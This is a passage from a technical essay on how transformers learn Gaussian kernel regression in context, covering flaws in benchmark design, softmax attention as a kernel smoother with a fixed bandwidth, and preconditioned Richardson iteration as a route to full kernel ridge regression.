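The readout does not cure the problem. Random weights give the bumps different heights and signs, but they don't make them any wider, and the 0.0076 in the table is for the weighted version. The curriculum can even create an appearance of learning. If the centres occupy only the active coordinates, the signal variance falls from 2.8 at the first stage to 0.0076 at the last, and the loss of a model that always outputs zero falls from 2.8 to 0.018 over the first 30,000 steps. (If the centres have all 20 coordinates from the start, the signal variance is only 0.024 even at the first stage.)

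A model can still learn something at d = 20, but most of it is simple. About half of the 0.0076 comes from a constant level that differs from task to task. Averaging 40 labels estimates this level well and leaves an error of 0.0041 against the noiseless target. With fewer than four labels, noise makes the average worse than predicting zero. A model that learned only to average labels would show a mild downward trend like the one Liu and colleagues describe.

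Copying the nearest example, however, fails badly here. The nearest of 40 inputs is typically about 2.6 away from the query, and the correlation between the two target values is about 0.7. Even with clean labels, copying would leave an error of about 60% of the signal variance. The copied label also adds noise of variance 0.01, which is more than the entire signal variance. The explanation based on dense examples therefore works in one dimension (the setting suggested by the paper's illustration of points in [−1, 1]) but not in 20.

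The same calculation suggests a more specific explanation for the spikes. A centre contributes noticeably only if it falls near the middle of the cube, so a few tasks account for much of the signal. An average over a modest number of test functions will therefore fluctuate. At d = 20, the standard deviation of the squared target is 2.7 times its mean, whereas it would be 1.4 times if the target were normally distributed. This explanation agrees with Liu's remark about sensitivity to geometry. A larger test set would reduce the fluctuation.

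### Rescaling and doubled inputs

One remedy is to rescale the labels, and Liu and colleagues state that they normalised outputs to unit variance in each batch. This helps only if the noise is added after rescaling. Their formula includes the noise in the label, which suggests that they rescale afterwards, as Garg's code does for noisy linear regression. If so, rescaling magnifies the noise as much as the signal.

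| Treatment of the labels at d = 20, h = 1.5 | Signal variance | Noise variance | Error of predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 0.0076 | 0.0100 | 0.0176 |
| Rescaled after adding noise | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Rescaled before adding noise | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Doubled inputs, no rescaling | 0.00014 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 |
| Doubled inputs, rescaled after adding noise | 0.013 | 0.987 | 1 |

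The errors in the last column are measured against noisy labels, so a model that predicted the function perfectly would still have an error of 0.57 in the second row. With the other settings (h = 1), only 0.4% of the rescaled variance at d = 20 would be signal, so every model's curve would be flat at about 1. A flat curve near zero therefore suggests that the bare version had no rescaling, or that the plot used a different scale.

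The order of operations also matters for a second result. Liu and colleagues report that doubling the input range from [−1, 1] to [−2, 2] significantly reduced the transformer's error on Gaussian kernel regression and made its error curve steadier. They argue that a wider range makes curvature easier to detect because terms such as x² and x³ hardly vary on the smaller one. That reasoning fits polynomials, which grow as the inputs move outward, but a sum of Gaussian bumps fades. Without rescaling, doubling the inputs at d = 20 cuts the signal variance by a factor of 56, which lowers the error of predicting zero on noisy labels by 42% without any learning.

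Rescaling after adding the noise would rule out this rival explanation, but then the labels with doubled inputs would be almost 99% noise and the error should go up. Rescaling before adding the noise keeps the signal at full strength, but the examples become less informative because the correlation between two target values at typical distances drops from about 0.5 to 0.06. In each case, doubling the inputs makes the function harder to predict relative to its own variance. The shrinking target is therefore the most likely reason for the reported gain. Plotting the zero baseline again on the doubled inputs would settle this, since the baseline would fall along with the model's error.

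### Examples so dense that copying is enough

Functions drawn from a Gaussian process with this kernel always have variance 1, so the target can't shrink toward zero. The task can still be trivial if the context points cover the input space closely. *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (2026), for example, places up to 64 context points at random on the interval from −2 to 2. With 64 points, h = 1 and clean labels, copying the nearest label gives an expected squared error of about 0.002, so a transformer that reached this error might only be copying.

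In one dimension, the average distance to the nearest of n examples is proportional to 1/n, so the error from copying its value falls roughly as 1/(n²h²). With 40 examples on [−1, 1], this error is about 0.015 at h = 0.3 and 0.12 at h = 0.1. The task can therefore be trivial by the end of a long prompt even if the first few positions are still a good test, so the learning curve should be read position by position.

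Adding dimensions quickly removes this shortcut. Yan and colleagues use five dimensions, h = 1 and 40 examples drawn uniformly from the cube. The nearest example is typically about three quarters of a bandwidth from the query, and copying at that distance has an expected error of 0.5. Reducing this error to 0.1 would require roughly 1,600 examples, or more than 10¹⁷ in 20 dimensions with the same bandwidth.

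### Bandwidths that are too narrow or too wide for the dimension

The GP version fails differently if h stays fixed as dimensions are added. The examples no longer help predict the value at the query, so the best prediction is close to zero and even a perfect learner has an error near 1.

This problem is well known in Bayesian optimisation, which looks for a function's maximum with few evaluations by fitting a GP to the points tried so far. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) measured how much a GP with a fixed bandwidth of 0.5 (equivalent to h = 1 on [−1, 1]ᵈ) could learn from evenly spread points in a unit cube. In 18 dimensions, the GP needed about 3,000 points to differ visibly from a model in which all function values are independent, and in 24 dimensions, 5,000 points were not enough.

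The distance between random points in a cube grows like √d, so the typical kernel value stays the same if h grows at the same rate. *Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore initialises the bandwidth at h = c√d, with c = 1 in its experiments. For synthetic regression in one to six dimensions, *Neural Bridge Processes* (2025) draws c between 0.1 and 0.6, with inputs on [−2, 2]ᵈ and 50 points per task split between context and targets.

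Scaling h up too much makes the functions too simple. In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out that if h grows faster than √d, the GP becomes a distribution over constant functions. They mapped the inputs onto a sphere, replaced the Gaussian kernel with a linear one, and found that this matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to 6,000 dimensions. They argue that when there are about as many observations as dimensions, there is barely enough data to fit even a linear model.

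*Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (Barthelmé, Amblard and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when the data stay fixed and the bandwidth goes to infinity. In this limit, regression with the Gaussian kernel becomes polynomial regression, in both its predictions and its uncertainty, if the height of the functions grows at the same time. In some of the paper's numerical examples, polynomial regression was a good approximation even when the kernel was far from flat. In an in-context experiment the height normally stays at 1, so as the bandwidth h increases, the functions become nearly linear and then nearly constant. A network can then match KRR with a straight-line fit or an average of the labels.

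For normally distributed inputs, one can calculate how much of a GP function a constant or a line explains. Let s² be the variance of each input coordinate. The best constant for each function explains a share of the variance equal to the average correlation between two random inputs,

C = (1 + 2s²/h²)^(−d/2)

and the best linear function adds a further C · d · s² / (h² + 2s²).

The table applies these formulas with s² = 1/3, the variance of uniform inputs on [−1, 1]. The last column gives an upper limit on prediction from 40 examples. Forty labels can determine at most 40 independent components of a function, and the limit assumes that they determine the 40 largest, without noise. Real prompts with random inputs fall short of this limit. The table's values, too, are calculated from the kernel's formula, not taken from published results.

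| d | h | Best constant | Best linear function | Ceiling with 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 34% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 27% | 47% | 99% |
| 5 | 1 | 28% | 56% | 89% |
| 20 | 1 | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 7% | 25% | 30% |
| 20 | 3 | 49% | 83% | 85% |
| 20 | √20 ≈ 4.5 | 72% | 95% | 96% |

In five dimensions there is a wide gap between the best linear function and the ceiling, so a network that can handle curvature can do much better than a linear one. In 20 dimensions the gap is never more than about six percentage points, whatever the bandwidth. At narrow bandwidths the functions have a lot of curvature that can't be inferred from 40 examples, and at wide ones they are almost linear. Fixing the signal variance in Liu's task alone would therefore not have made d = 20 a good test of nonlinear learning with 41 points.

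This matches theory for large d. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) reports that KRR can learn at most a linear approximation to its target when the number of examples n grows in proportion to d. *Sharp Asymptotics of Kernel Ridge Regression Beyond the Linear Regime* (2022) describes the general pattern, in which KRR learns only polynomials of degree less than k when n is well above dᵏ⁻¹ but well below dᵏ. For d = 20, KRR would start to learn quadratic terms when n is on the order of 400, and cubic terms at around 8,000.

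Changing the bandwidth may not avoid the staircase. In *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021) proved that with a bandwidth proportional to √d, a broad class of kernels that includes the Gaussian can consistently learn only low-degree polynomials. With a bandwidth that grows more slowly, the fitted function tends to zero almost everywhere. They also fitted 100 noiseless values of a sine wave that depends on only one coordinate. As they added irrelevant coordinates, the fit degenerated into a straight line. In another experiment, with 2,000 examples and a cubic target, the Gaussian kernel did best when 2h² was about equal to d, but they conjecture that no bandwidth overcomes the barrier.

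These theorems concern fixed targets and large n and d, so they don't give exact thresholds for a prompt of 40 examples. They also cover only the kernel method, which could matter for sums of bumps, where KRR is not the best predictor.

The distribution of the inputs also matters. Yan and colleagues trained separate transformers on inputs that were uniform on the cube, normal with a standard deviation of 0.6, or uniform on the unit sphere, all with d = 5 and h = 1. The best linear function explains about 59% of the variance on the cube, 53% on the normal inputs and 80% on the sphere. No two points on the sphere are more than two bandwidths apart, so the functions curve less across the inputs. A low error on the sphere is therefore weaker evidence of nonlinear learning than the same error on the normal inputs.

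### Choosing the dimension, bandwidth, range and context length

An experimenter can detect all of these problems before training any network. The order of the steps matters because the context length limits the choice of dimension, which in turn limits the choice of bandwidth.

1. **Choose the dimension to suit the context length.** A quadratic function of d variables has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients, and a prompt with fewer examples than that can't reveal curvature in every direction. With 40 examples the limit is seven dimensions, and noisy labels call for fewer. A test in 20 dimensions needs at least 231 examples.

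2. **Set the bandwidth relative to the spread of the inputs.** For GP functions, doubling the inputs has the same effect as halving h. The correlation at a typical distance is about exp(−d·s²/h²). The designs in the table with one, two and five dimensions have h between about 0.5 and 0.8 times s√d, which is a reasonable place to start. A much smaller h makes the examples uninformative, while a much larger one makes the functions nearly linear.

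3. **Fix the signal variance before adding noise.** GP functions need no adjustment. For sums of bumps, the designer can calculate the variance as above and divide the noiseless function by its square root, using the same constant for every task. Rescaling each batch separately ties a task's labels to the other tasks in the batch, and doing it after the noise hides a vanishing signal. A very small variance before rescaling is itself a warning, since a few unusual tasks will dominate the average.

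4. **Calculate what simple rules achieve at every context length.** Many rules predict a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. If a is the list of weights, the expected squared error on a GP function is 1 − 2aᵀk(q) + aᵀ(K + σ²I)a. This covers predicting zero, averaging, copying, linear least squares and KRR itself, and the designer needs to draw only inputs, not functions. A few thousand random prompts give reliable averages.

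5. **Adjust the settings until KRR is clearly better than every simple rule.** If copying comes too close, shorten the prompt or reduce h. For instance, with d = 1 and h = 0.3, going from 40 examples to 10 raises the error of copying from about 0.015 to about 0.2. If a linear fit comes too close, reduce h or widen the input range. If even KRR barely improves on predicting zero, increase h, add examples or remove dimensions.

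6. **Repeat the calculation for every altered test.** A change in the input range or the dimension also changes the error of predicting zero and the error of KRR.

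## How softmax attention averages nearby examples

A single attention head can implement the kernel smoother, which averages the context labels with weights that fall with distance from the query. When all input vectors have the same norm, the softmax formula is identical to the smoother's, and the scale of one learned matrix sets the bandwidth. That matrix doesn't change after training, so a model that relies on one such head uses the same bandwidth on every prompt.

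### From dot products to distances

Suppose that each context token holds an input xᵢ together with its label yᵢ. (In the prompts of Garg and colleagues the two alternate, so an earlier layer has to combine them first.) The head multiplies the context inputs by a key matrix and the query q by a query matrix, then takes dot products. Only the combination of the two matrices matters, so we can write it as a single matrix M. The score of example i is xᵢᵀMq, and the head outputs

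Σᵢ yᵢ exp(xᵢᵀMq) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢᵀMq)

Now let M be w times the identity matrix, so that the score is w·xᵢᵀq. Expanding the squared distance gives ‖xᵢ − q‖² = ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖q‖² − 2xᵢᵀq, and therefore

exp(w·xᵢᵀq) = exp(w‖q‖²/2) · exp(w‖xᵢ‖²/2) · exp(−w‖xᵢ − q‖²/2)

The first factor is the same for every example, so it cancels when softmax divides by the sum. If all context inputs have the same length, the second factor cancels too, leaving the Gaussian kernel with h² = 1/w, normalised to sum to one. A head with w = 4 is a kernel smoother of bandwidth 0.5, and one with w = 100 has bandwidth 0.1. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) expresses the same relation using the softmax temperature, the number that divides the scores. The bandwidth is the square root of this temperature.

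The identity fails when inputs have unequal lengths. The head still computes a weighted average, and *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) describes it as a smoother with an exponential kernel, but the weights no longer depend on distance alone. In the earlier example with inputs 0 and 1, take w = 1 and a query at 0. Both dot products are zero, so the head weights the examples equally, even though one input equals the query. The distortion grows as the window narrows. For inputs drawn uniformly from the cube [−1, 1]⁵, the squared length has a standard deviation of 0.67. An input whose squared length exceeds another's by this amount gets, relative to the other, 1.4 times the weight it should at w = 1 and 28 times at w = 10. Of the three input distributions that Yan and colleagues used, only the sphere gives inputs of equal length.

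A deeper network can remove the unwanted factor if an earlier layer adds −‖xᵢ‖²/2 to each key as an extra coordinate. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete construction in which four layers compute the squared distances and a fifth applies softmax to them. This network computes the Gaussian kernel smoother exactly for inputs of any length, but its number of heads is proportional to the number of examples times the dimension.

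Whether the query token attends to itself also matters. Its similarity to itself is 1, and its label slot holds a zero, so for inputs of equal length the output becomes

Σᵢ k(xᵢ, q) yᵢ / (1 + Σᵢ k(xᵢ, q))

This returns to zero when all the examples are far away, as KRR does. A model that returns to zero far from the data may therefore still be doing only one round of averaging.

### Pretraining sets the bandwidth

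The identity leaves open which w a trained head ends up with. Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, answered this for a single softmax head. In their setup, each task has its own function f, n inputs drawn from the unit sphere in d dimensions, and label noise of variance σ². The head minimises the expected squared difference between its output and the noiseless value f(q). They proved that, for families of functions that look the same from every direction, the best M is a multiple of the identity. Pretraining therefore comes down to choosing one number. With aᵢ for the softmax weights, the loss is

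E[(Σᵢ aᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f(q)))²] + σ² E[Σᵢ aᵢ²]

The first term measures how much the function's values at the examples differ from its value at the query. The second is the noise left after averaging. Narrowing the window shrinks the first term and increases the second.

The same trade-off produced the minimax rate for averaging in a window. With a window of radius 1/√w and functions of Lipschitz constant L, the first term is about L²/w and the second about σ²·w^(d/2)/n, so they balance when

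w ∝ Λ^(2/(d+2)), where Λ = nL²/σ²

The best window is narrower when the function is steeper, there are more examples or there is less noise. Collins and colleagues proved bounds of this form for two families. For functions with two slopes that meet at a kink, built from the ReLU function max(z, 0), the optimal w lies between Λ^(1/(d+2)) and Λ^(2/(d+2)), up to constants. For affine functions (linear functions plus a constant), the exponents are 1/(d+4) and 2(d+2)/((d+1)(d+4)), which are 0.11 and 0.26 in five dimensions.

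These exponents are small. In five dimensions, making the kinked functions ten times as steep multiplies Λ by 100. If w followed either exponent exactly, it would rise by a factor of 1.9 or 3.7, and the bandwidth would shrink by a factor of only 1.4 or 1.9. In several dimensions, narrowing the window quickly reduces the number of examples in it, so the noise term soon limits further narrowing.

Their simulations agree with the theory on the direction of each effect. With d = 5 and a baseline of L = 1, σ = 0.01 and n = 20, the learned M was larger for steeper functions, both for the kinked family and for cosines cos(L·uᵀx) with a random direction u. M also grew faster during training when n was larger and more slowly when the noise was stronger. Because the plots show M during training, they are better evidence for the ordering than for the exponents.

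The head can also learn the shape of the window. When the functions are linear and depend on only k of the d input directions, Collins and colleagues proved that the best M ignores the other directions, under restrictive conditions (no label noise, or only two examples). In simulations with d = 10 and k = 2, softmax heads learned the relevant plane for affine, quadratic and cosine tasks. *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning* (2026) also treats the predictor as a kernel smoother on projected inputs in its error analysis. For functions drawn with the ordinary Gaussian kernel, all directions matter equally, so the window should be round.

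### Transfer between function families

If pretraining stores only a bandwidth, a head trained on one family of functions should work on any other family of similar steepness. Collins and colleagues tested this by training separate heads on affine, kinked and cosine functions, all with L = 1, and testing each head on all three families (d = 5, n = 200, σ = 0.01). The errors were similar for every pairing, so the head trained on cosines had learned nothing that it could not have learned from affine functions.

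The next experiment kept the test functions at L = 1 and varied the steepness of the training functions. Heads trained on cosines with L = 0.1 or L = 10 did much worse than a head trained at L = 1. (The paper's text describes the L = 1 head as trained on affine functions, but the figure's caption lists cosines.) A companion theorem for the kinked family gives a lower bound on the loss when the test functions are steeper or flatter than the training functions. On steeper functions the window is too wide and the prediction is biased, while on flatter ones it is too narrow and leaves noise that a wider average would have removed.

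The failures are small in absolute terms. A cosine with L = 1 barely varies over this sphere, with a mean of 0.90 and a variance of 0.010, so averaging all 200 labels gives a squared error of about 0.01. A head trained at L = 0.1, where the functions are practically constant, should roughly average all the labels. The L = 10 case is harder to interpret. The nearest of 200 random points is typically about 0.4 away, and over that distance the cosine can go through more than half a cycle, so even the closest label is a poor guide. A narrow window is not obviously best there, and the published comparison includes test errors but not the learned windows.

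### Why linear attention cannot adjust its window

Linear attention drops the exponential and the division, so its prediction is Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀMq. Doubling M doubles every weight and leaves their ratios unchanged. With softmax, doubling M squares the ratio between any two weights, which narrows the window. Linear attention has no setting that concentrates the weight on close examples.

Collins and colleagues proved that linear attention's loss on the kinked functions is at least a constant times L², however many examples it gets. Part of this loss comes from the lack of a constant term rather than the missing window. The prediction is a linear function of q with no constant term, so it changes sign when q does. It therefore cannot represent the random constant between −L and L that each kinked function includes, which alone adds L²/3 to the loss. A comparison on functions without this constant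 would better isolate the effect of the window.

*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) compares softmax and linear attention on classification. It describes both as taking one step of gradient descent, with softmax attention also using a Gaussian kernel and a step size that adapts to the context. When the kernel width was fixed at a poor value, the adaptive step size helped little. The width learned in pretraining was therefore essential to softmax's advantage, though not its only source.

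### Copying the nearest example

As w grows without limit, the bandwidth goes to zero and all the weight moves to the nearest example. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, proved that gradient descent can take a softmax layer to this limit. In their setup, the inputs are uniform on a sphere, the labels can be random signs unrelated to the inputs, and the correct answer is defined as the label of the nearest example.

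The proof starts from a special initialisation where only two numbers change during training. One is the sharpness w. The other suppresses the query's attention to itself, because the query would otherwise get the most weight and contribute a zero to the average. Both numbers grow indefinitely and the loss goes to zero, even though it is not convex. But they grow only logarithmically with the number of training steps. If w is proportional to log k after k steps, halving the bandwidth requires raising the number of steps to the fourth power.

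In simulations with 16 to 64 examples in 8 or 16 dimensions, stochastic gradient descent from random weights also converged to the rule, but more slowly with longer prompts and higher dimensions. The trained layer still copies the nearest example's label when the inputs follow a different distribution on the sphere, if that example is closer by a clear margin than any example with a different label.

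The theorem shows that copying is easy to learn when copying is the task, but it does not imply that a head trained on smooth functions will learn to copy. When the labels are noisy, the analysis by Collins and colleagues predicts a finite w.

A softmax window also has no sharp cutoff. Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction...*, studied majority votes among the K nearest examples. They proved that when K is odd and at least 3, and the prompt contains at least K + 2 examples, a one-layer transformer gives the wrong answer on some prompt whatever its weights, even when the distances are well separated. Intuitively, when K = 3, a window wide enough to weight three examples almost equally also gives weight to the fourth, while a narrow one gives the nearest example more weight than the next two combined. The same layer succeeds if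 it can write K − 1 intermediate steps, picking out one more neighbour each time and masking those already used.

### Attention scores in trained networks

All these theorems concern one layer or weights set by hand. Shen and colleagues studied trained five-layer networks. The functions to be learned were random combinations of ten spherical harmonics (smooth waves on the surface of a sphere in three dimensions), with noiseless labels. After training the networks on 50,000 tasks, they compared the last layer's attention scores with the kernel exp(−‖x − x'‖²), which has a bandwidth of 0.71 in the convention used here.

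| Context examples | Mean correlation | Mean p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

The highest average correlation, 0.86, comes from prompts of four examples, where strong correlations often arise by chance. If four pairs of numbers are unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so a correlation of at least 0.86 in either direction occurs 14% of the time. The tendency toward positive correlation across thousands of prompts is still real, but the four-example average is probably too high. The accompanying histogram omits negative correlations, and only 4,588 of the 5,000 correlations were positive. With the other 412 at or below zero, a mean of 0.86 would require a standard deviation of at least 0.26. The paper reports 0.21, so its average seems to exclude those 412 cases.

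A more basic problem, which longer prompts do not remove, is that any score that falls with distance will correlate with a Gaussian. For points spread evenly over this sphere, the plain dot product, which falls linearly with squared distance, has a correlation of 0.90 with the comparison kernel. That is higher than anything in the table, even though the dot product involves no exponential. The low values in the table don't count against a Gaussian window either. A perfectly Gaussian window 2.8 times narrower than the comparison kernel would have a correlation of 0.65, and the best window should become narrower as the prompt gets longer. A much stronger test would fit the bandwidth separately for each prompt length, then compare the fit with other decreasing functions. The current experiment supports the claim that the last layer gives more weight to examples near the query, which is informative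 in a five-layer network but doesn't establish kernel smoothing.

### The kernel reading of language models

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, applied the idea to language models. They assumed that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which unobserved states generate the words. From this, they proved that the ideal prediction approaches a similarity-weighted average of the labels in the prompt as the number of examples grows, to within an error that depends on how far the task departs from the training text. The similarity is an inner product of internal representations, which the paper connects to attention by a "loose analogy".

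As evidence, they prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, with labelled film reviews. For each of its 448 attention heads, they averaged the labels, weighted by that head's attention. The best head's average matched the model's answer on 89.2% of the reviews. On five other classification tasks, the best heads' averages matched between 63% and 84% of the model's answers.

Picking the best of 448 heads inflates the measured agreement, and agreement does not show that the model uses that head to reach its answer. Han and colleagues note that the account does not explain why language models are sensitive to the order of the examples, which a kernel smoother ignores, or why they often do well even when the labels in the prompt are random. The study makes it plausible that some heads in one older model gather labels by similarity, but it gives no evidence about whether that similarity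 is Gaussian.

### What a fixed bandwidth predicts

This mechanism implies that a head trained on Gaussian kernel regression at one function bandwidth h should do well at that bandwidth and lose accuracy on both rougher and smoother functions. The table shows the effect for examples spaced 0.05 apart along a long line, with label noise of variance 0.1 and GP functions of variance 1. In this setting, the best smoother for h = 0.3 has a bandwidth of about 0.09. The table gives this smoother's expected squared error on functions with other values of h, calculated from the kernel's formula.

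| h of the functions | Smoother fixed at 0.09 | Smoother at its best bandwidth | KRR with the correct h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.147 | 0.048 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The fixed smoother has three times the error of a retuned one on the rougher functions, because it averages over real variation, and twice the error on the smoother functions, because it averages over too few examples. Its absolute error still falls from 0.021 to 0.016 on the smoother functions, so an experimenter who looked only at absolute error would miss the failure.

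The best smoothing bandwidth (0.09) is also much smaller than the h of the functions (0.3). The window of a trained head is unlikely to equal h, since it also depends on the noise and the spacing of the examples. The spacing is a difficulty even when the functions stay the same, because a model trained at every context length uses the same w with one example as with forty, although Λ is forty times larger at the end of the prompt. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* notes that some recent models adapt the effective bandwidth to sequence length.

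### Inferring the bandwidth from the context

A model with more layers does not have to accept a fixed window. Multiplying all the scores by a factor c turns w into cw, and a network can do this by making the query vector c times as long after an earlier layer has estimated how rough the function is. The labels contain the necessary evidence. For a GP function with noise variance σ², two labels at distance r differ by an average squared amount of

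2(1 − exp(−r²/(2h²))) + 2σ²

so large differences between close neighbours point to a small h or strong noise, and the way the differences grow with distance separates the two. A model trained on a single h has no reason to learn any of this. The 12-layer transformers of Yan and colleagues all saw h = 1, so their closeness to KRR, which the next section takes up, cannot settle whether transformers infer a bandwidth.

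Recent theory suggests that training on varied functions lets a transformer adapt to their smoothness. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) considers pretraining on tasks with different degrees of smoothness, then testing on functions that all share one of those degrees, which the model is not told. The paper proves that the transformer's error still falls at the best rate for that degree, so it learns faster on smoother functions. This holds even if the distribution of test functions differs somewhat from the training distribution for that degree. A predictor with one fixed bandwidth could not achieve the best rate for every degree.

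*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for deep networks with a generalised form of linear attention. There, each context has a hidden variable that governs the task. The optimal network infers this variable adaptively and passes a summary of the context to the query. The bandwidth h would be such a variable in a GP task where it varies.

Neither result comes from a network trained on Gaussian-kernel functions with varying h. The degree of smoothness in the first result is also a different property from h, because every function drawn with the Gaussian kernel is infinitely smooth, whatever the value of h. A direct test would draw a new h for each training task, keep the input distribution fixed so that the inputs do not reveal h, and compare the trained model with two versions of KRR, one given each task's true h and the other using the single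 h that works best on average. A model that infers h should start close to the fixed-h version and move towards the true-h version as the prompt grows.

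## How a deep transformer can solve the full kernel regression problem

Unlike the kernel smoother, KRR corrects for overlap among the examples, which requires solving a linear system. A transformer with several layers can approach the solution one step at a time. Yan and colleagues worked out how a standard softmax transformer could do this, and trained 12-layer transformers whose predictions came close to KRR's. Their data do not show which algorithm the trained networks use.

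### What averaging misses

Suppose the query is at 0, one example is at −1 and nine are at +1, with bandwidth h = 1 and label noise of variance 0.0025. All ten examples are equally far from the query, so the smoother gives each 10% of the weight, and the nine on the right get 90% in total. But the labels are nearly clean, so nine examples at one spot are barely more informative than one. KRR gives a weight of 0.53 to the left label and 0.06 to each right label, so each side gets about the same total. If the left label is 1 and the others are all −1, the smoother predicts −0.8 and KRR predicts almost exactly 0.

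On functions drawn from the matching GP, the smoother's expected squared error here is 0.63. With only one example on each side it would be 0.36, so the eight extra examples increase the error. KRR's error is 0.35 in both cases.

The textbook way to solve KRR's system, (K + λI)w = y, is elimination, which removes one unknown at a time and so needs more steps as the number of examples grows. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which applies the same operation to all tokens at once, so it is better suited to a method that starts from a rough guess for all the coefficients and improves them together.

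### The iteration term by term

Lewis Fry Richardson published such a method in 1911, in a paper that applied it to the stresses in a masonry dam. The version that Yan and colleagues use, preconditioned Richardson iteration, repeats the update

w ← w + η D⁻¹ (y − Kw − λw)

- **w** is the current list of coefficients, one for each example, and starts at zero.
- **Kw** is the height of the current curve at each context input. It is the only term that involves more than one example.
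- **y − Kw − λw** is the residual, the amount by which each equation is still violated.
- **D⁻¹** divides the residual of example i by sᵢ = Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), which measures how crowded the neighbourhood of xᵢ is. It is 1 for an isolated example and at least 9 for one of nine copies. All nine copies adjust at the same time, so each one needs only a ninth of the correction.
- **η** is the step size.

Dividing by D is the preconditioning. Without it, the iteration diverges if the step size η exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of K + λI. (The matrix only rescales certain patterns of values across the examples, and its eigenvalues are the scaling factors.) Kang and colleagues proved that for normally distributed inputs this limit shrinks like 1/n as the number of examples n grows. For points on the unit sphere in five dimensions with h = 1, it falls from about 0.4 with 10 examples to 0.12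 with 40. A trained network uses the same weights for every prompt length, so a step size that is safe with 40 examples would make convergence needlessly slow with 10.

Dividing by D keeps the limit close to 2 at every length. Yan and colleagues confirmed this pattern numerically for all three of their input distributions. But when they gave each version its own best step size, both needed about the same number of steps. Preconditioning therefore lets one step size work for every prompt, but it doesn't make the method faster.

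### The two-point example again

The earlier example had the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), h = 1, λ = 0 and a query at 1.5. The similarity between the two inputs is 0.607, so both have s = 1.607. With a step size of 1, the first update divides each label by 1.607, which gives w = (0, 0.62). The prediction at the query is 0.62 × 0.882 = 0.55.

The curve is now at 0.38 at the first input, where the label is 0, and at 0.62 at the second, where the label is 1, so the residuals are −0.38 and 0.38. Dividing them by 1.607 and adding the results to w gives (−0.24, 0.86), and the prediction rises to 0.68.

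| Steps | w₁ | w₂ | Weight on the label at 0 | Prediction at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 2 | −0.24 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| 3 | −0.41 | 1.03 | −0.03 | 0.78 |
| 5 | −0.65 | 1.27 | −0.16 | 0.91 |
| 10 | −0.88 | 1.51 | −0.29 | 1.04 |
| 20 | −0.95 | 1.58 | −0.33 | 1.08 |
| KRR | −0.96 | 1.58 | −0.33 | 1.08 |

Each step closes about 24% of the remaining gap. (The labels are 0 and 1, so the prediction also equals the weight on the label at 1.)

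### Why stopping early resembles local averaging

After one step of size 1, the prediction for any prompt is

Σᵢ k(xᵢ, q) yᵢ / sᵢ

This is a sum of labels with positive weights that decrease with distance from the query. It differs from the kernel smoother only in the divisor, which measures crowding around each example instead of around the query. In the two-point example, the weights are 0.20 and 0.55. They have the same ratio as the smoother's 0.27 and 0.73 but add up to 0.75, so the result is a local average shrunk towards zero.

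Both weights are still positive after two steps. The weight on the farther label turns negative at the third step, when the iteration starts to correct for overlap, and the prediction first exceeds the largest label at the eighth step. A network that could run only two or three such steps would be hard to distinguish from one that averages the labels.

The iteration is slow because it fits what neighbouring examples have in common long before it fits how they differ. If both labels in the example were equal, one step would give the exact solution. Fitting the difference between the labels takes many steps, and it takes more when the points are closer. At a distance of 0.1, each step removes only 0.25% of the remaining error in the difference.

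The same ordering holds in larger problems. A pattern with eigenvalue μ in the matrix D⁻¹K loses a fraction ημ of its error at each step (ignoring λ). For many examples on the five-dimensional sphere with h = 1, we can calculate the eigenvalues from the kernel's formula:

| Part of the function | Share of variance | Error removed per step (η = 1) | Error left after 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 41% | 100% | 0% |
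| Linear | 39% | 19% | 7% |
| Quadratic | 16% | 2.7% | 72% |
| Cubic | 4% | 0.3% | 96% |

The iteration finds the overall level at once and the slope within a dozen steps, but most of the curvature has to wait.

Stopping early can help when the labels are noisy. For two inputs 0.05 apart, noise of variance 0.0025 adds twice as much variance to the difference between their labels as the function does. Stopping before the iteration fits such differences has an effect similar to using a larger λ in KRR.

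### What attention does and what the feed-forward layers do

Besides attention, each transformer block has a feed-forward layer (or MLP), which transforms each token separately. In the construction by Yan and colleagues, each example has one token, which holds xᵢ, yᵢ, the squared length of xᵢ and some initially empty slots for intermediate results. One of those slots stores the coefficient wᵢ.

Because the tokens include squared lengths, a single attention head can use −‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2h²) as its score, even for inputs of unequal length. If the head reads wⱼ from each token, softmax returns

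Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) wⱼ / Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

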